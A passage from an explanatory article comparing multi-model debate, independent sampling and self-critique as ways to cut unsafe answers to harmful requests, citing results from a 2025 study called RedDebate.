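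The strongest evidence for debate comes from a safety task. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gave harmful requests to three small models, which read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds while another model questioned them. On one benchmark, 28.9% of the debaters' answers were unsafe, compared with 42.7% when each model gave five independent answers, which used more tokens per model than the debate. However, a perfect filter that picked a safe answer whenever the five included one would have lowered the 42.7% to 29.7%, almost the same as the debate.

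Asad and colleagues also report that debate beat self-critique when both used the same number of output tokens. The debaters' memory of earlier failures may account for much of that result. Without it, their rate was 28.9%, far worse than the 8.3% for models that criticised their own answers using written principles. With lessons from earlier failures to look up, the debaters' rate fell to 6.4%. On a second benchmark, which spread harmful requests over a conversation, debate was better even without the memory, at 5.8% against 11.2%. An operator choosing between a council and self-review would need to test both on its own tasks, and give the single model the same written lessons as the council.
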